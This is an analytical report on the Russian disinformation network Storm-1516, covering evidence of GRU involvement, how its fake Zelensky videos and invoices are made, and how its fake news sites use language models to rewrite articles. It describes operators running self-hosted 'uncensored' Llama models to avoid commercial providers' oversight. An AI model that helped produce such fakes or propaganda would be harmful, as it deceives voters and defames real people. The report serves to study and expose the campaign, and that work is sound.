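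Other evidence points to Prigozhin's old organisation, Lakhta. On 20 October 2023 somebody registered azov-france.fr, a website that VIGINUM attributes to Lakhta with high confidence. Ten days later Storm-1516 released false testimony from an Algerian who claimed to have joined Ukraine's Azov battalion, apparently to draw attention to the site. In late December Storm-1516 did the same for another Lakhta website, which posed as a Ukrainian site promoting gender transition. VIGINUM concluded that both operations required coordination between the two groups. This doesn't rule out GRU control, because Prigozhin had died that August and the GRU may have taken over some of his people. But it makes it less likely that Storm-1516 is the work of Korovin's center alone.

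### Germany and the European Union, December 2025

On 12 December 2025 the German Foreign Ministry summoned the Russian ambassador, Sergey Nechayev. The ministry's spokesman, Giese, presented two findings together, and several news reports merged them.

One concerned a cyberattack on German air traffic control in August 2024. Germany attributed it to the hacking group APT28, or Fancy Bear, and said its intelligence proved that the GRU was responsible. The other concerned Storm-1516. *Germany Blames Russia for Cyberattack on Air Safety, Election Interference* (Khera, 2025) reported that the spokesman could "state definitively" that Russia had used the campaign to try to influence and destabilise the federal election in February.

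The definite finding about Storm-1516 concerned Russia, and Giese linked the GRU to it less directly. According to Online.UA's *Germany accuses Russia of large-scale cyberattack and disinformation campaign*, he cited "reliable information" that the Center for Geopolitical Expertise and the Two-Headed Eagle Movement were behind the campaign. Ukrinform's *German MFA summons Russian ambassador over national security threat* adds that the GRU supported both groups, which could mean anything from occasional money to daily instructions.

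Some coverage made the claim sound stronger. Insurance Journal's *Germany Summons Russian Envoy Over Surge in Cyberattacks* (2025) reported that Germany cited clear evidence of GRU involvement in both incidents. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Germany summons Russian ambassador over alleged sabotage, cyberattacks and election interference* (2025) went further and reported that investigators believed the GRU itself had tried to influence the election. The German broadcaster DW attributed the cyberattack to the GRU but the election campaign to Russia. DW's version is closest to the words the other outlets quote.

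The spokesman told reporters that Germany had "absolutely solid proof", but would not describe it because that would mean discussing how German intelligence works. Outsiders have to take the finding on trust. Germany did mention the Two-Headed Eagle Movement, which the Treasury had not done a year earlier, and this is one reason to think that Germany did more than repeat Washington.

#### Russia's denial

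Nechayev rejected the accusations as "unfounded, unjustified, and absurd", according to *Russian ambassador rejects German accusations of state involvement in cyberattack on DFS* (2025), from the Russian state news agency TASS. He called the summons an unfriendly step meant to stir up anti-Russian feeling and destroy relations between the two countries. His embassy said Germany had accused Russian state agencies, "in particular, the GRU", of controlling both groups. This is a stronger charge than Giese made in public about Storm-1516. German diplomats may have gone further in private, or the embassy may have exaggerated the charge.

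The denial covered Russian state involvement in hacker groups in general, and Russia did not say who else might have run the campaign. Russia would probably have issued the same statement whether the accusation was true or false, so it is hardly evidence either way. However, keeping the evidence secret makes an accusation easier to dismiss as unfounded.

#### The EU's entry on Dougan

On 15 December 2025 the EU added 12 people and two entities to its sanctions list for Russia's destabilising activities abroad, according to Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2568* (2025). Dougan was one of them. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, wrote in its statement of reasons that he "is publicly accused" of running the CopyCop network from Moscow and "supporting Storm-1516 activities". This wording repeats an accusation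 that others had already made and adds no new evidence. It may reflect legal caution, since people on the list can challenge their listing in the EU's courts.

The EU's entry may also have Dougan's date of birth wrong. It gives 15 December 1976, which would mean he turns 50 in December 2026, but Lyndell, who had his private messages, says he turned 50 a few months after July 2022, about four years earlier.

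The EU had sanctioned Unit 29155 itself a year earlier, on 16 December 2024. Agence Europe's *Hybrid threats* describes the unit as known for foreign assassinations and destabilisation. Dougan is listed under the same sanctions regime, but that is not evidence that the unit employed him.

### The Ukrainian claims

Ukrainian intelligence made the most specific recent allegation, which Bloomberg reported in its April 2026 investigation. According to Meduza's summary, Unit 29155 under Oleg Kushnir paid for Storm-1516's servers and the AI tools used to make the fakes, and Khoroshenky coordinates the operation.

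Ukraine is at war with Russia and is Storm-1516's main target. Its intelligence service has an interest in tying the fakes to the GRU unit with the worst reputation, because that makes Western governments more likely to respond. But it also has more reason than almost anyone to collect information on the GRU, and probably better access. It makes sense to treat its claims as leads and give more weight to those that someone else has confirmed.

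Most of what the Ukrainian service said was already public. The Treasury had written about GRU money for a server and websites sixteen months earlier, and the *Post* had named Khoroshenky before that. The Ukrainian service may have confirmed these points from its own sources or only repeated them. Kushnir's name seems to be the main addition, and Meduza's summary does not mention any document supporting it. There is also some doubt about the unit, because gnidaproject notes that a larger GRU body, the Special Activities Service, has reportedly absorbed Unit 29155. The Ukrainian service may have used the name most people still use.

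### How many of the sources are independent?

The evidence comes from fewer independent sources than the number of official statements suggests. VIGINUM took the account of Khoroshenky's payments and meetings from the *Post* and the Treasury, and the EU referred to public accusations. Lyndell describes Khoroshenky's post at the center as a cover and links to a programme for what appears to be the same 2022 conference that VIGINUM had used as evidence. The European intelligence service behind the *Post*'s documents could have shared them with Washington or Berlin, so the *Post*, the Treasury and the German government may partly depend on the same material.

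Dougan's hacked files provide the best independent check. The *Post*'s documents described payments from Khoroshenky to Dougan starting in April 2022, and receipts in the hacked files confirm that Khoroshenky was paying him that year. This makes the rest of the European service's account more believable, including its claim that Khoroshenky was a GRU officer.

### Four claims about the GRU

Saying that the GRU is behind Storm-1516 can mean that the agency paid for parts of the operation, coordinated it, commands it, or shares it with the Presidential Administration. The sources support these claims to different degrees.

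| Source | What it supports | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Treasury | The GRU paid for the center's server and websites and directed its work on the 2024 election | Stated as fact, with no evidence published |
| VIGINUM | An intelligence service may coordinate the operation | Not confirmed |
| German government, via Ukrinform | The GRU supports two groups behind the operation | "Credible information", with evidence withheld |
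| Ukrainian intelligence, via Meduza | Unit 29155 paid for servers and AI tools, and its officer coordinates the operation | Stated as fact by a party to the war |
| Dougan's hacked files | Khoroshenky paid Dougan and gave him material to post | Strong on the payments, weak on the GRU |
| gnidaproject | The operators coordinate with the Presidential Administration, and probably with the GRU | The GRU's exact role "not entirely clear" |

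#### Payment

The evidence leaves little doubt that the GRU paid for part of Storm-1516. The Treasury's account, the *Post*'s documents and Dougan's receipts are consistent with one another, and VIGINUM's search makes it likely that the man who sent the receipts worked for the GRU.

However, they concern only Korovin's center, Dougan, and the server and websites, mostly between 2022 and 2024. None of them shows who has paid for the throwaway websites since 2025, or for the performers in the videos. At least some money seems to have come through another channel. VIGINUM reports that Simeon Boikov, a pro-Russian activist who took refuge in Russia's consulate in Sydney, apparently helped to contact and pay at least one American influencer. Boikov has ties to the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The GRU could have supplied that money too, but the published evidence does not show it.

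#### Coordination

The evidence for coordination is also fairly good, at least for the campaign against the 2024 US election. The Treasury described a GRU officer who directed the center's staff, and the *Post*'s documents described regular meetings between Khoroshenky, Korovin and Dougan from 2022. VIGINUM did not confirm the coordination, but this is only slight evidence against it, because the agency worked mainly from technical traces and public sources, which seldom reveal what people discuss in meetings. It is less certain that the arrangement continued after 2024. The Ukrainian service describes Khoroshenky's role in the present tense, but Dougan's importance had declined by then.

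#### Command

Showing that the GRU commands Storm-1516 would require evidence that GRU officers choose the targets, approve the stories and can stop them throughout the operation. The Treasury's word "directed" comes closest, but it applies only to one organisation's work on one election.

Some of the evidence suggests a looser relationship. According to the *Post*'s documents, Korovin wrote to the Russian Defence Ministry in 2019 and offered to have his center wage "an internet war against the United States on its own territory". He sounds more like a contractor seeking work than a subordinate. Dougan's contacts with the FSB would also be odd if he had answered only to the GRU. The cooperation with Lakhta further complicates the case for GRU control.

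But the GRU may still control the network, even if only loosely, and Unit 29155 is not known for discipline. The intelligence services may also have evidence they cannot publish. Judging by the public evidence, the claim that the GRU alone commands Storm-1516 is possible but unproven, and probably too simple.

American officials made a stronger public case about who controlled another operation, Doppelganger. In 2024 the US Justice Department released an affidavit in which an FBI agent testified that the Social Design Agency, the contractor behind Doppelganger, worked under the Presidential Administration's "direction and control" (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026, *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West*). The Treasury's press release about the center included no such testimony.

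#### A shared operation

The evidence best fits a division of labour between the GRU and the Presidential Administration. Two European intelligence officials told Bloomberg that Kiriyenko directs Russia's information war against the West. In the leaked Social Design Agency chats, Zakharova wrote, "We're waiting for the go-ahead from SVK". Laine and colleagues point out that SVK are Kiriyenko's initials. The same files contain reports on two Storm-1516 fakes, one about Pashinyan's supposed mansion and the other about a Dubai apartment that Zelensky had supposedly bought for his mother.

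Laine and colleagues also give some evidence that Zakharova's contact "Edward Bernays" worked with an intelligence service. He sent her an overview of an operation called "Green Synagogues", in which men poured green paint on synagogues in Paris. A Serbian court later convicted three men over that attack and others, and found that "structures of the intelligence service of the Russian Federation" had directed them. The quoted phrase does not single out the GRU, but the court reached its finding separately from the leak.

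The case is weaker for Storm-1516 itself. Laine and colleagues warn that many of the leaked files have no clear author, so it is not always possible to tell whether a document came from the Social Design Agency, the administration or somewhere else. This is a reason to be less confident than gnidaproject about who wrote the campaign reports. Zakharova's message about waiting for Kiriyenko does not show that he approved a Storm-1516 story.

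## How a fake story and its video are made

Storm-1516's stories mostly follow a template that investigators use to recognise them: a believable scandal, an invented witness, a forged document and a short video styled as testimony or a news report. The makers use AI for much of the work on faces and voices. People still seem to choose the claims, and forging an invoice takes little more than ordinary image editing.

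### Choosing the claim

The operators pick claims that "reinforce ideas people already want to believe", according to the summary of *The Russian Operation Using AI Fakes to Target Voters*. Their favourite claim is that Volodymyr Zelensky and the people around him steal Western aid to buy luxuries. VIGINUM found this theme in 14 of the 77 operations it analysed. The supposed purchases included a hotel in the French ski resort of Courchevel, the singer Sting's villa in Tuscany and a car that had belonged to Hitler.

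The theme has a small basis in fact. DW's *New fakes on Zelenskyy's purported wealth* (2024) notes that the Pandora Papers, a 2021 leak of offshore finance documents, suggest that Zelensky owned an offshore shell company. This probably makes false stories about him buying villas easier to believe, though it isn't evidence that he stole aid.

Reusing a familiar theme also saves work, since a new story needs only a new object and a new price. In October 2025 the fake story was that Zelensky had bought a ranch in Wyoming for $79 million. The makers imitated an estate agent's marketing film, and somebody registered a copy of the real agent's website six days before the first post, according to *Storm-1516*, a case study by Alethea, a company that sells monitoring of such campaigns. Alethea counted at least 13 earlier property deals that the operation had invented for Zelensky.

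### The fake Bugatti purchase

The Bugatti story is set on 7 June 2024, when Zelensky and his wife, Olena Zelenska, were visiting France. It appeared on 1 July on a French-language website called Vérité Cachée ("hidden truth"). The site was nine days old, according to VOA, the American public broadcaster. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation told The Independent that the story was meant to discredit the country's leaders before a NATO summit.

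#### The witness

The witness was "Jacques Bertin", who presented himself on Instagram as a salesman at a real dealership in a Paris suburb. His profile had only four posts, and DW found no trace of him elsewhere online. He declared his support for Ukraine and welcomed the Zelenskys to the "Bugatti family", whereas the supposed Cartier intern of 2023 had a complaint to make. He was a clever choice of witness because a salesman would know about the purchase and a friendly one would seem to have no reason to lie.

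Storm-1516 can also reuse an invented witness. In the earliest operation that VIGINUM attributes to the network, from August 2023, a fictitious journalist named Mohammed Al-Alawi reported that Zelensky's mother-in-law had bought a $5 million property in an Egyptian resort. That December, a man posing as his brother accused Ukrainian intelligence of murdering Al-Alawi, which gave a reason why nobody could find him. Egypt's interior ministry issued a denial.

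#### The invoice

The invoice in the Bugatti fake contained several errors. The fact-checking site Lead Stories noted that it had no line for a VAT number and misspelled the suburb of Neuilly-sur-Seine (Malashenko, 2024, *Fake Invoice And Digitally Manipulated Video*). It also gave the car's starting price as €3.91 million instead of €3.8 million, according to autoevolution's *Bugatti Tourbillon sales invoice to Ukrainian First Lady*. The dealership added that the descriptions of the options were inaccurate and the graphic design was out of date.

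The forgers also left out the currency. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, found that some posts gave the total of 4.5 million in dollars and others in euros. The omission may have been another slip, but it let people sharing the story use whichever currency suited their audience.

A financial crime specialist whom Malashenko consulted noticed that the bank details included a "BSB", which is an Australian code. VIGINUM thinks the forgers may work from photographs of real documents they find online, so the code could have come from an Australian invoice. It does not necessarily point to Simeon Boikov, the activist in Sydney who helped to spread the story.

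#### The video

DW observed that the salesman moved stiffly, that his gestures and tone did not suit the news, and that his French was full of mistakes. Clément Briens, a researcher at Recorded Future, told CNN that the video also had cuts, a strange accent and odd lip movements (Mezzofiore, 2024, *Deepfake video targeting Zelensky’s wife linked to Russian disinformation campaign*).

Malashenko also ran the clip through three detection tools, and all three flagged it as inauthentic. Clarity, a company that develops deepfake detection, told Mezzofiore that it had "a high certainty for AI manipulations", mostly around the middle of the face. If that is right, the makers may have started with footage of a real person and altered his face and mouth. They could also have generated the whole man from a still picture. None of these accounts identifies original footage.

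### The fake BBC report about a stolen Cézanne

The makers sometimes also present a fake video as a real broadcaster's work to make it more believable. On the night of 22 March 2026, thieves stole paintings by Cézanne, Renoir and Matisse from the Magnani Rocca Foundation near Parma, Italy. A month later, a video with the BBC News logo circulated on X. It showed the stolen Cézanne, a still life with cherries, hanging behind Zelensky in his office.

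Much of the material was genuine. The BBC had reported the theft and interviewed Chris Marinello, who runs a company that recovers stolen art. The makers reused that interview, but placed his remarks about stolen art passing through Eastern Europe after the section on Zelensky, which gave his words a meaning he had not intended. Marinello confirmed that the words were his but called the report "completely fake" (Malashenko, 2026, *FAKE BBC Report Purported to Prove Zelenskyy Had Stolen Cézanne Painting*).

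The footage of Zelensky was real too, except for the wall behind him. Malashenko and StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking project, traced it to an address Zelensky had recorded on 19 January, two months before the theft. Schumann (2026), in *Does Zelenskyy have a stolen painting in his office?*, traced it instead to an Associated Press interview from about the same time. The fact-checkers agree that the painting actually on the wall was by Andrii Chebotaru, an artist from Crimea. He told Schumann that it showed Mount Demerdzhi, near the Crimean town of Alushta, and that he had painted it before Russia occupied the peninsula.

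According to Schumann, the makers used AI to generate the narrator's voice and altered images of the presidential website. The narrator says that the president's office published the video on the site and later removed it, so anyone who searched the site and found nothing would seem to have confirmed the story.

#### Who made it

Investigators disagree about who was behind the Cézanne fake. Bloomberg attributes it to Storm-1516. According to BB.LV's *Stolen Painting* (2026), gnidaproject told the broadcaster France 24 that impersonating well-known media was a classic Storm-1516 tactic. Schumann links the fake to Matryoshka, a separate Russian operation that specialises in such impersonation, so the format does little to identify the source. The subject fits Storm-1516 better, because the network has spread other stories about Zelensky's luxurious tastes.

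A similar fake from July 2026 gives Bloomberg's attribution some support. After thieves stole jewellery worth nearly €4 million from the Lalique museum in France, another fake BBC report showed Olena Zelenska wearing one of the missing pendants. Its makers used footage from the Zelenskys' visit to Paris on 13 July, among other material, and added the pendant with editing software, according to StopFake's *Fake stolen Lalique pendant found on Olena Zelenska*. *FAKE BBC Report Claims Olena Zelenska Was Spotted Wearing Stolen Lalique Pendant* (Malashenko, 2026) lists its_The_Dr among the X accounts that shared the fake. Alethea had already linked that account to Storm-1516 material and found that it was the first to post the Wyoming ranch video on X, nine months earlier. But accounts like this sometimes share fakes from several operations, so the connection is only suggestive.

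Fake news reports have become common well beyond Storm-1516. NewsGuard has counted 906 fake reports that Russian campaigns published under the names of real media outlets, including DW and *Der Spiegel* (Wannenmacher, 2026, *Russische Medienfälschungen*).

### From hired actors to synthetic people

In 2023 the operators relied mainly on people. VIGINUM estimated that in more than half of the operations up to March 2025 that it studied, they recruited someone to read a voice-over, play a whistleblower or appear in a staged scene. They matched performers to stories, according to Facta's *Storm-1516, the pro-Russian disinformation operation threatening the public debate* (2025). An Arabic speaker narrated a video about Ukraine recruiting Islamic State fighters, and a Spanish speaker one about Zelensky buying cocaine in Argentina.

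Some of these performers worked outside Russia. VIGINUM found the same French-speaking man in three operations, twice in Paris and once in Courchevel, and suspects that the operators recruit performers like him through online services. The acting was often poor. Most performers just read out a text, and many of those speaking French or English had strong Eastern European accents.

#### Faces

According to VIGINUM, the network was using artificial voices or images by February 2024. Before then, many of the supposed whistleblowers hid their faces. With AI, the operators could show a face without the risk that someone would identify the performer, as someone did with the Cartier video.

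At first the operators often used the faces of real people who had nothing to do with the story. Facta reported that they digitally recreated a former adviser to Marcus Faber, the chairman of the German parliament's defence committee, and made him appear to say that Faber was a Russian agent. They probably did the same with a former pupil at Tim Walz's school during the American election campaign. A real person makes a story easier to believe because viewers can look him up, but he can also publicly deny it.

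One fake story accused Brigitte Macron of sexually harassing a student. According to The Ukrainian Week, the man who told the story was invented, and AI had generated his face and voice.

By 2026, AI probably had a part in most of the videos, but the share with no actor at all is unknown. In June 2026, The Ukrainian Week cited a Microsoft count of more than 1,000 AI-generated videos in the first quarter, which suggests that synthetic people had become the norm. The same article also reported that most of the performers were filmed in St Petersburg and that only some of the faces were artificial. Both can be true if the operators film an actor and then use AI to change the face or voice, or to produce copies in other languages. Meduza's summary of Bloomberg's findings fits this reading, since it describes the audio and video as "processed" with AI.

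#### Voices

Fake voices take less work than fake faces, because a narrator never has to appear on screen. American intelligence officials judged that a Storm-1516 video from April 2024, about a supposed CIA troll farm in Kyiv, used a synthetic voice. In August 2024, one of the network's websites published three audio files in which Barack Obama appeared to discuss the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. VIGINUM thinks AI probably generated them.

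People still do some of this work, too. VIGINUM believes that actors voiced a supposedly leaked phone call between Zelensky and his wife. The call was in surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian, so whoever planned it had thought about how the president might talk at home.

Some fakes keep real footage of a person and replace only the voice. *The AI videos supercharging Russia's online disinformation campaigns*, Mosolova's February 2026 report for the BBC, describes one made from a video that King's College London had posted of Alan Read, a theatre professor there. In the fake, a copy of Read's voice attacks Emmanuel Macron. Read discovered it when an obscure account tagged him. NewsGuard linked the video to Matryoshka, not Storm-1516, but Ukraine's center for countering disinformation also lists real footage with synthetic sound among the common types of Russian fake, according to The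 Odessa Journal.

#### Scripts and translations

There is much less evidence about who writes the video scripts. The published accounts of Dougan's files describe instructions to an AI for writing articles, but none for the videos. VIGINUM assumes that the operators sent the performers their lines. The operators could easily have used a language model for a first draft, but an investigator can rarely detect this from a few spoken sentences.

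Bad translation is easier to notice. The operators have worked in at least six languages, sometimes badly. Facta reported that one invented French environmental journalist posted in clumsy French. The Bugatti salesman's French was worse. Language models usually write better French than that, so a person may have written those lines, or the software that generated the speech may have garbled a correct text. According to Mosolova, the Polish government's spokesman said viewers could spot Russian syntax in videos from December 2025 in which AI-generated young women called for Poland to leave the EU. Nobody Mosolova quotes attributes those videos to Storm-1516.

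#### Documents

Most of the forged documents look like the work of people with editing software. VIGINUM found fake invoices, government papers, public registers, film posters and social media screenshots. For one video, the forgers invented a British newspaper article and dated it after the video's release. An image generator may have helped with some of these, but it would not normally be necessary, and a careless person could easily have made the errors in the Bugatti invoice.

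### How far the flaws still help

Visible faults, such as a head that moves separately from the body or lips that don't match the speech, are still good evidence that a video is fake. But fakes are getting harder to spot, and Mosolova says they became much more realistic after OpenAI released a new video generator. OpenAI watermarks that generator's videos, but some cheaper competitors don't watermark theirs. Finding nothing wrong with a video in 2026 is therefore only weak evidence that it is genuine.

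The Bugatti video got some 18 million views on X within 24 hours despite its obvious flaws. Many viewers presumably didn't speak French and couldn't hear the mistakes, and some copies had Russian subtitles.

Spelling mistakes in documents are also likely to become less useful as clues, because a language model can correct them in seconds. Forgers will find it harder to get a specialised price or a bank code right, and they cannot change the real company's records. Bugatti normally refuses to discuss its customers, but it told VOA that Zelenska was not one of them. That was stronger evidence than anything in the picture, though it depended on a company that had the records and was willing to answer.

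Some of the work is still careless. After the robbery at the Louvre in October 2025, a video purportedly from Ukraine's anti-corruption agency claimed that investigators had found the missing jewels in the home of a Ukrainian billionaire. DW found it full of technical and factual errors.

#### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Detection software has played a smaller public role in the newer cases. It gave four clear results for the Bugatti video in 2024. For the Cézanne fake, Malashenko, Schumann, StopFake and Full Fact's *Fake BBC News report about stolen Cézanne painting appearing in Zelenskyy video* (2026) gave no detector scores. Instead, they found the original footage, compared the paintings and asked the people involved. Schumann identified the voice-over as AI-generated but did not explain how.

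A tool that checks faces would probably not have helped much there, because Marinello's face and words were genuine and, as far as the fact-checks show, the makers changed only the background of the Zelensky footage. A detector might have caught the narrator's voice, but genuine news videos can use synthetic narration too.

Searching for the original works only when the makers have altered existing material. If they generate the entire scene, investigators have to rely on denials and on traces outside the video. The registration dates of Vérité Cachée and the false estate agent's site were useful traces. A new social media account can be another, but the operators sometimes use older accounts. According to Facta, the French environmental journalist's X account dated from 2018 but began posting about the environment twelve days before his video came out.

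## The fake news websites and their AI-written articles

Most articles on Storm-1516's fake news websites are real news. The operators take them from genuine outlets, have a language model rewrite them and publish them in bulk, alongside sections on entertainment, lifestyle and technology. A planted story, such as one about a politician's secret villa, then appears among hundreds of ordinary reports, so a reader who follows a link to it and looks around sees what seems to be a working newspaper.

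Planted stories make up very little of the content. Recorded Future examined 35 American-themed sites that the operators registered on 29 January 2025. By September, only six had carried one of the operation's own stories or appeared on social media. The other 29 were still republishing rewritten news. Recorded Future thinks the operators register addresses in batches and leave the sites idle, or let the AI fill them, until they need one for a story. They don't always plan so far ahead. Vérité Cachée was only nine days old when it carried the Bugatti story.

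### Invented newspapers

Until mid-2025 most of the sites posed as local news outlets that had never existed. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's biggest disinformation machine isn't RT* (2025) mentions a Boston Times and a London Crier, with AI-generated logos. Despite their local names, the American sites in Recorded Future's sample mostly covered national and international news, including a lot about Russia's war in Ukraine.

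According to *Hacking Democracy* (Šlerka, 2025), the operators built 102 sites for the German election of February 2025, with names such as "Hamburger Post" and "Berliner Wochenzeitung". The AI articles that filled the sites paraphrased the right-wing magazine *Compact* and the pro-Russian blog *Nachdenkseiten*. By April most of the sites had stopped publishing or gone offline.

Recorded Future counted the sites it had attributed to the network in 2025, up to mid-September:

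| Type of site | Number |
|---|---|
| German sites for the February election | 94 |
| Invented American outlets | 35 |
| Invented French outlets | at least 141 |
| Clone of France Télévisions, the French public broadcaster | 1 |
| "Truefact", an invented fact-checking organisation | 9 |
| Canadian sites | 2 |
| Others, including sites aimed at Armenia and Dougan's own projects | at least 12 |

These add up to 294, which Recorded Future rounds up to "over 300". The number of separate sites is probably lower, because from March 2025 the operators also published mirrors, which are copies of one French site under the address of another. More than 35 of the about 140 addresses on Recorded Future's French list are mirrors, which leaves roughly 100 different French sites and about 260 sites in all. VIGINUM's total of 293 by late March included sites from earlier years, so the two counts overlap,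 and comparing them does not show how fast the network grew.

Mirror sites make the network harder to take down. The operators had already lost DC Weekly's address to Njalla, a provider that legally owns the addresses its customers use, according to gnidaproject's *Disinformation update*.

The Truefact sites published in languages the network had not used before, including Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. A language model makes it easy to add a language, but a person still has to finish the website, and several of the Truefact sites kept the sample title from their design template, "The World Times".

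### How a language model rewrites the news

The clearest evidence of how the articles are made is text left in them by mistake. A language model often adds a remark addressed to its user before or after the text it writes. If software posts the output and nobody reads it first, the remark goes online too. In *Generative propaganda*, a study in *PNAS Nexus*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) used such remarks to work out what happened at DC Weekly.

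The model first scored articles from other outlets for importance. It gave 75 to both a Fox News report on alleged abuses by the American tax authority and a report on a threat to police officers. Presumably the operators, or their software, then picked the articles with the highest scores.

Next, the model rewrote the chosen article according to instructions about its slant. According to one leftover note, the text "favors Republicans and Trump while portraying Democrats and Biden in a negative light". The slant came from the tone and framing. The rewritten articles generally kept the facts, people, quotations and pictures of the originals, so the researchers could match the two.

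The sites were still making the same kind of mistake in 2025. That February, a site with a Houston nickname published a model's reply to its operator, including an offer to format the answer as JSON, a standard layout that lets software tell a headline from the body of an article. In June, a site called Silver City News ran an "exclusive" about a supposed Russian plan for massive retaliation against Ukraine. The article ended with a note that the rewrite aimed to give "a clear and concise summary of the original text". The story was one of the network's plants, so the operators seem to put some of their own inventions through the same rewriting process as the filler.

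### From OpenAI to self-hosted models

DC Weekly's operators started with a commercial model. On the first day they used AI, one article stated that it "has been generated using OpenAI's GPT-3 language model". Models often output the wrong version name for themselves, but this model was probably OpenAI's.

Recorded Future concluded in September 2025 that the network had very likely moved to running openly available models on its own machines. Some of the evidence came from Dougan. In January 2025, at a round table in Moscow, he mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama, a model family that Meta lets anyone download. In a French television interview, his screen showed a script that used Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer. Recorded Future also found a login page for a self-hosted chatbot on a site linked to him. Together with the Treasury's account of a GRU-funded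 AI server, this evidence strongly supports Recorded Future's conclusion.

It is less certain which model Dougan used. The leftover text from February 2025 gave the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2023. Recorded Future compared this date with the Llama models, allowed for some error in it, and named two popular uncensored versions of Llama 3 as likely candidates. Their popularity is weak evidence that Dougan used either one, and he could have used another version or several.

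Dougan said he wanted different models because Western ones were biased. He complained at the round table that no very good models existed "to amplify Russian news", and said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to train one on. But bias does not fully explain his preference, because DC Weekly had got plenty of slanted articles out of OpenAI's model in 2023. Commercial providers can also see what their customers request and close their accounts. This was probably a reason too, since the Center for Geopolitical Expertise had built its own server to avoid similar problems with foreign hosting companies.

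The self-hosted Llama versions that Recorded Future named are small, and the changes that stop a model from refusing requests can also make it worse at following instructions. Recorded Future thinks this contributed to the leftover text. But DC Weekly had the same problem with OpenAI's model, so the lack of proofreading probably matters at least as much. Much better open models have come out since, and the operators can use them.

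### What AI changed at DC Weekly

Wack and colleagues, including Linvill and Warren, had a rare chance to measure how AI affected a real propaganda outlet, because DC Weekly switched to AI abruptly, on 20 September 2023, and the researchers had downloaded almost everything it had published. They compared articles from before and after the switch. The 22,889 articles ran from April to November 2023, at a rate of more than 90 a day.

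Before the switch, the site mostly copied articles word for word from RT and The Gateway Pundit, a hard-right American site, and replaced the original outlet's name with its own. Afterwards it mostly rewrote articles from Fox News and Russian state media.

#### Volume

After the switch, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Output had dropped sharply in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier period before the drop as the baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase. They also ran a regression discontinuity analysis, which tests for a sudden jump at a cut-off date, and found a significant one.

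AI may not have caused the whole increase. The operators could also have hired people or received more money at the same time, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out other internal changes. The slump before the switch suggests that something was being reorganised.

#### Range of topics

The researchers used a statistical model to sort the text into 28 topics and estimate how much of each article belonged to each topic. They then calculated each article's entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of topic i. Entropy is zero if an article belongs entirely to one topic and rises as the article spreads over more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55 percent, although the paper describes it as almost double.

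This measure is also an average over single articles, so it shows that each article mixed more topics, not necessarily that the site covered a wider range. The change of sources is more direct evidence of a wider range. An operator who can only copy needs articles that already have the right slant, but one with a model can use it to add the slant to a mainstream report or translate a Russian one.

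A second test used another language model to judge how confidently one could say that an article dealt with a given subject, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Subject | June 2023 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| International news | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |

Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 could explain much of this, so the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. Coverage of guns and crime still rose considerably. The researchers could not tell whether the operators intended this increase or caused it by accident when they changed their method.

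#### Persuasion

For the survey experiment, the researchers randomly picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. They showed articles from one period or the other to American adults, balanced by age, gender and political affiliation, and analysed 880 responses. Participants rated from one to five how far they agreed with the article's main claim and how credible they found the website.

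Both kinds of article raised readers' agreement with the main claim substantially above the baseline. The older, copied articles raised it slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. The website's credibility was practically the same in both periods (a difference of 0.012 when rescaled to 0–1, p = 0.513).

AI let DC Weekly publish more propaganda of about the same quality. That still helps the operators, because the articles used for comparison were by professional partisan writers. But with only ten articles from each period, the study could have missed a difference in quality. The researchers also chose the main claim of each article, though baseline agreement with the claims didn't differ between the periods.

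The experiment's biggest limit is that the articles, picked at random, were almost certainly filler, because DC Weekly planted little more than a dozen invented stories. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether anybody believes the story of Zelensky's yachts. Participants were also paid to read the articles, while most people online would never have opened them. The study covers only one website and one early model.

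### Imitation parties, campaigns and armies

Some sites pose as an organisation instead of a newspaper. Another issue of gnidaproject's *Disinformation update* lists copies of a French army recruitment site (March 2024) and of the websites of President Macron's coalition Ensemble (June 2024), Kamala Harris's campaign (September 2024), the German armed forces (November 2024) and Friedrich Merz (May 2025). These sites need less filler, because readers don't expect a recruitment page to cover the news. They can also make a false claim appear to come from the people it is meant to embarrass.

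Recorded Future also found sites that posed as political movements. One claimed to be a grassroots campaign for Alberta's independence from Canada and, unusually for this network, had its own TikTok account and YouTube channel. Another claimed to be a French royalist party, but Recorded Future found no mention of the party elsewhere online and could not tell what the site was for.

In June 2025 the operators used a site posing as Armenia's Green Party to accuse the French company Orano of plotting to bury nuclear waste in an Armenian national park. The site cited "French media reports". Its source was an article published two days earlier on one of the network's own fake French news sites.

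### Clones of real outlets

Huet and colleagues found that the network mainly used invented outlets until July 2025, and has since repeatedly copied the names and logos of real ones and used similar web addresses. The France Télévisions clone fits this timing. The operators registered it on 22 July and used it two days later to claim that the French government had sold its stake in the energy company EDF to a Ukrainian deputy prime minister.

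The network had already impersonated the BBC, and that April it had released videos in the style of *The Sun* and South Africa's SABC News, so the change was one of emphasis. Cloning a real outlet lets the operators use its reputation instead of building up a believable newspaper of their own, but it also gives the outlet a reason to complain.

The operators don't always choose outlets with good reputations. In February 2026 they cloned France-Soir to claim that Jeffrey Epstein's emails linked Macron to young boys. France-Soir is an anti-establishment site that NewsGuard says has repeatedly published false content itself. The operators had also copied the far-right site Fdesouche for a story that Macron had an IQ of 89. Readers of such sites already tend to dislike Macron, so the operators may have cared more about reaching a sympathetic audience than about the outlet's authority.

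#### Stolen names and photographs

Many of the fake articles carry the name of a real journalist. Earlier sites used AI-generated profiles of reporters who didn't exist, so a search for them would find nothing. The Record's *Russia-linked group spoofing European journalists to spread disinformation* describes how the operators put real reporters' names and photographs on false stories about France, Armenia, Germany, Moldova and Norway.

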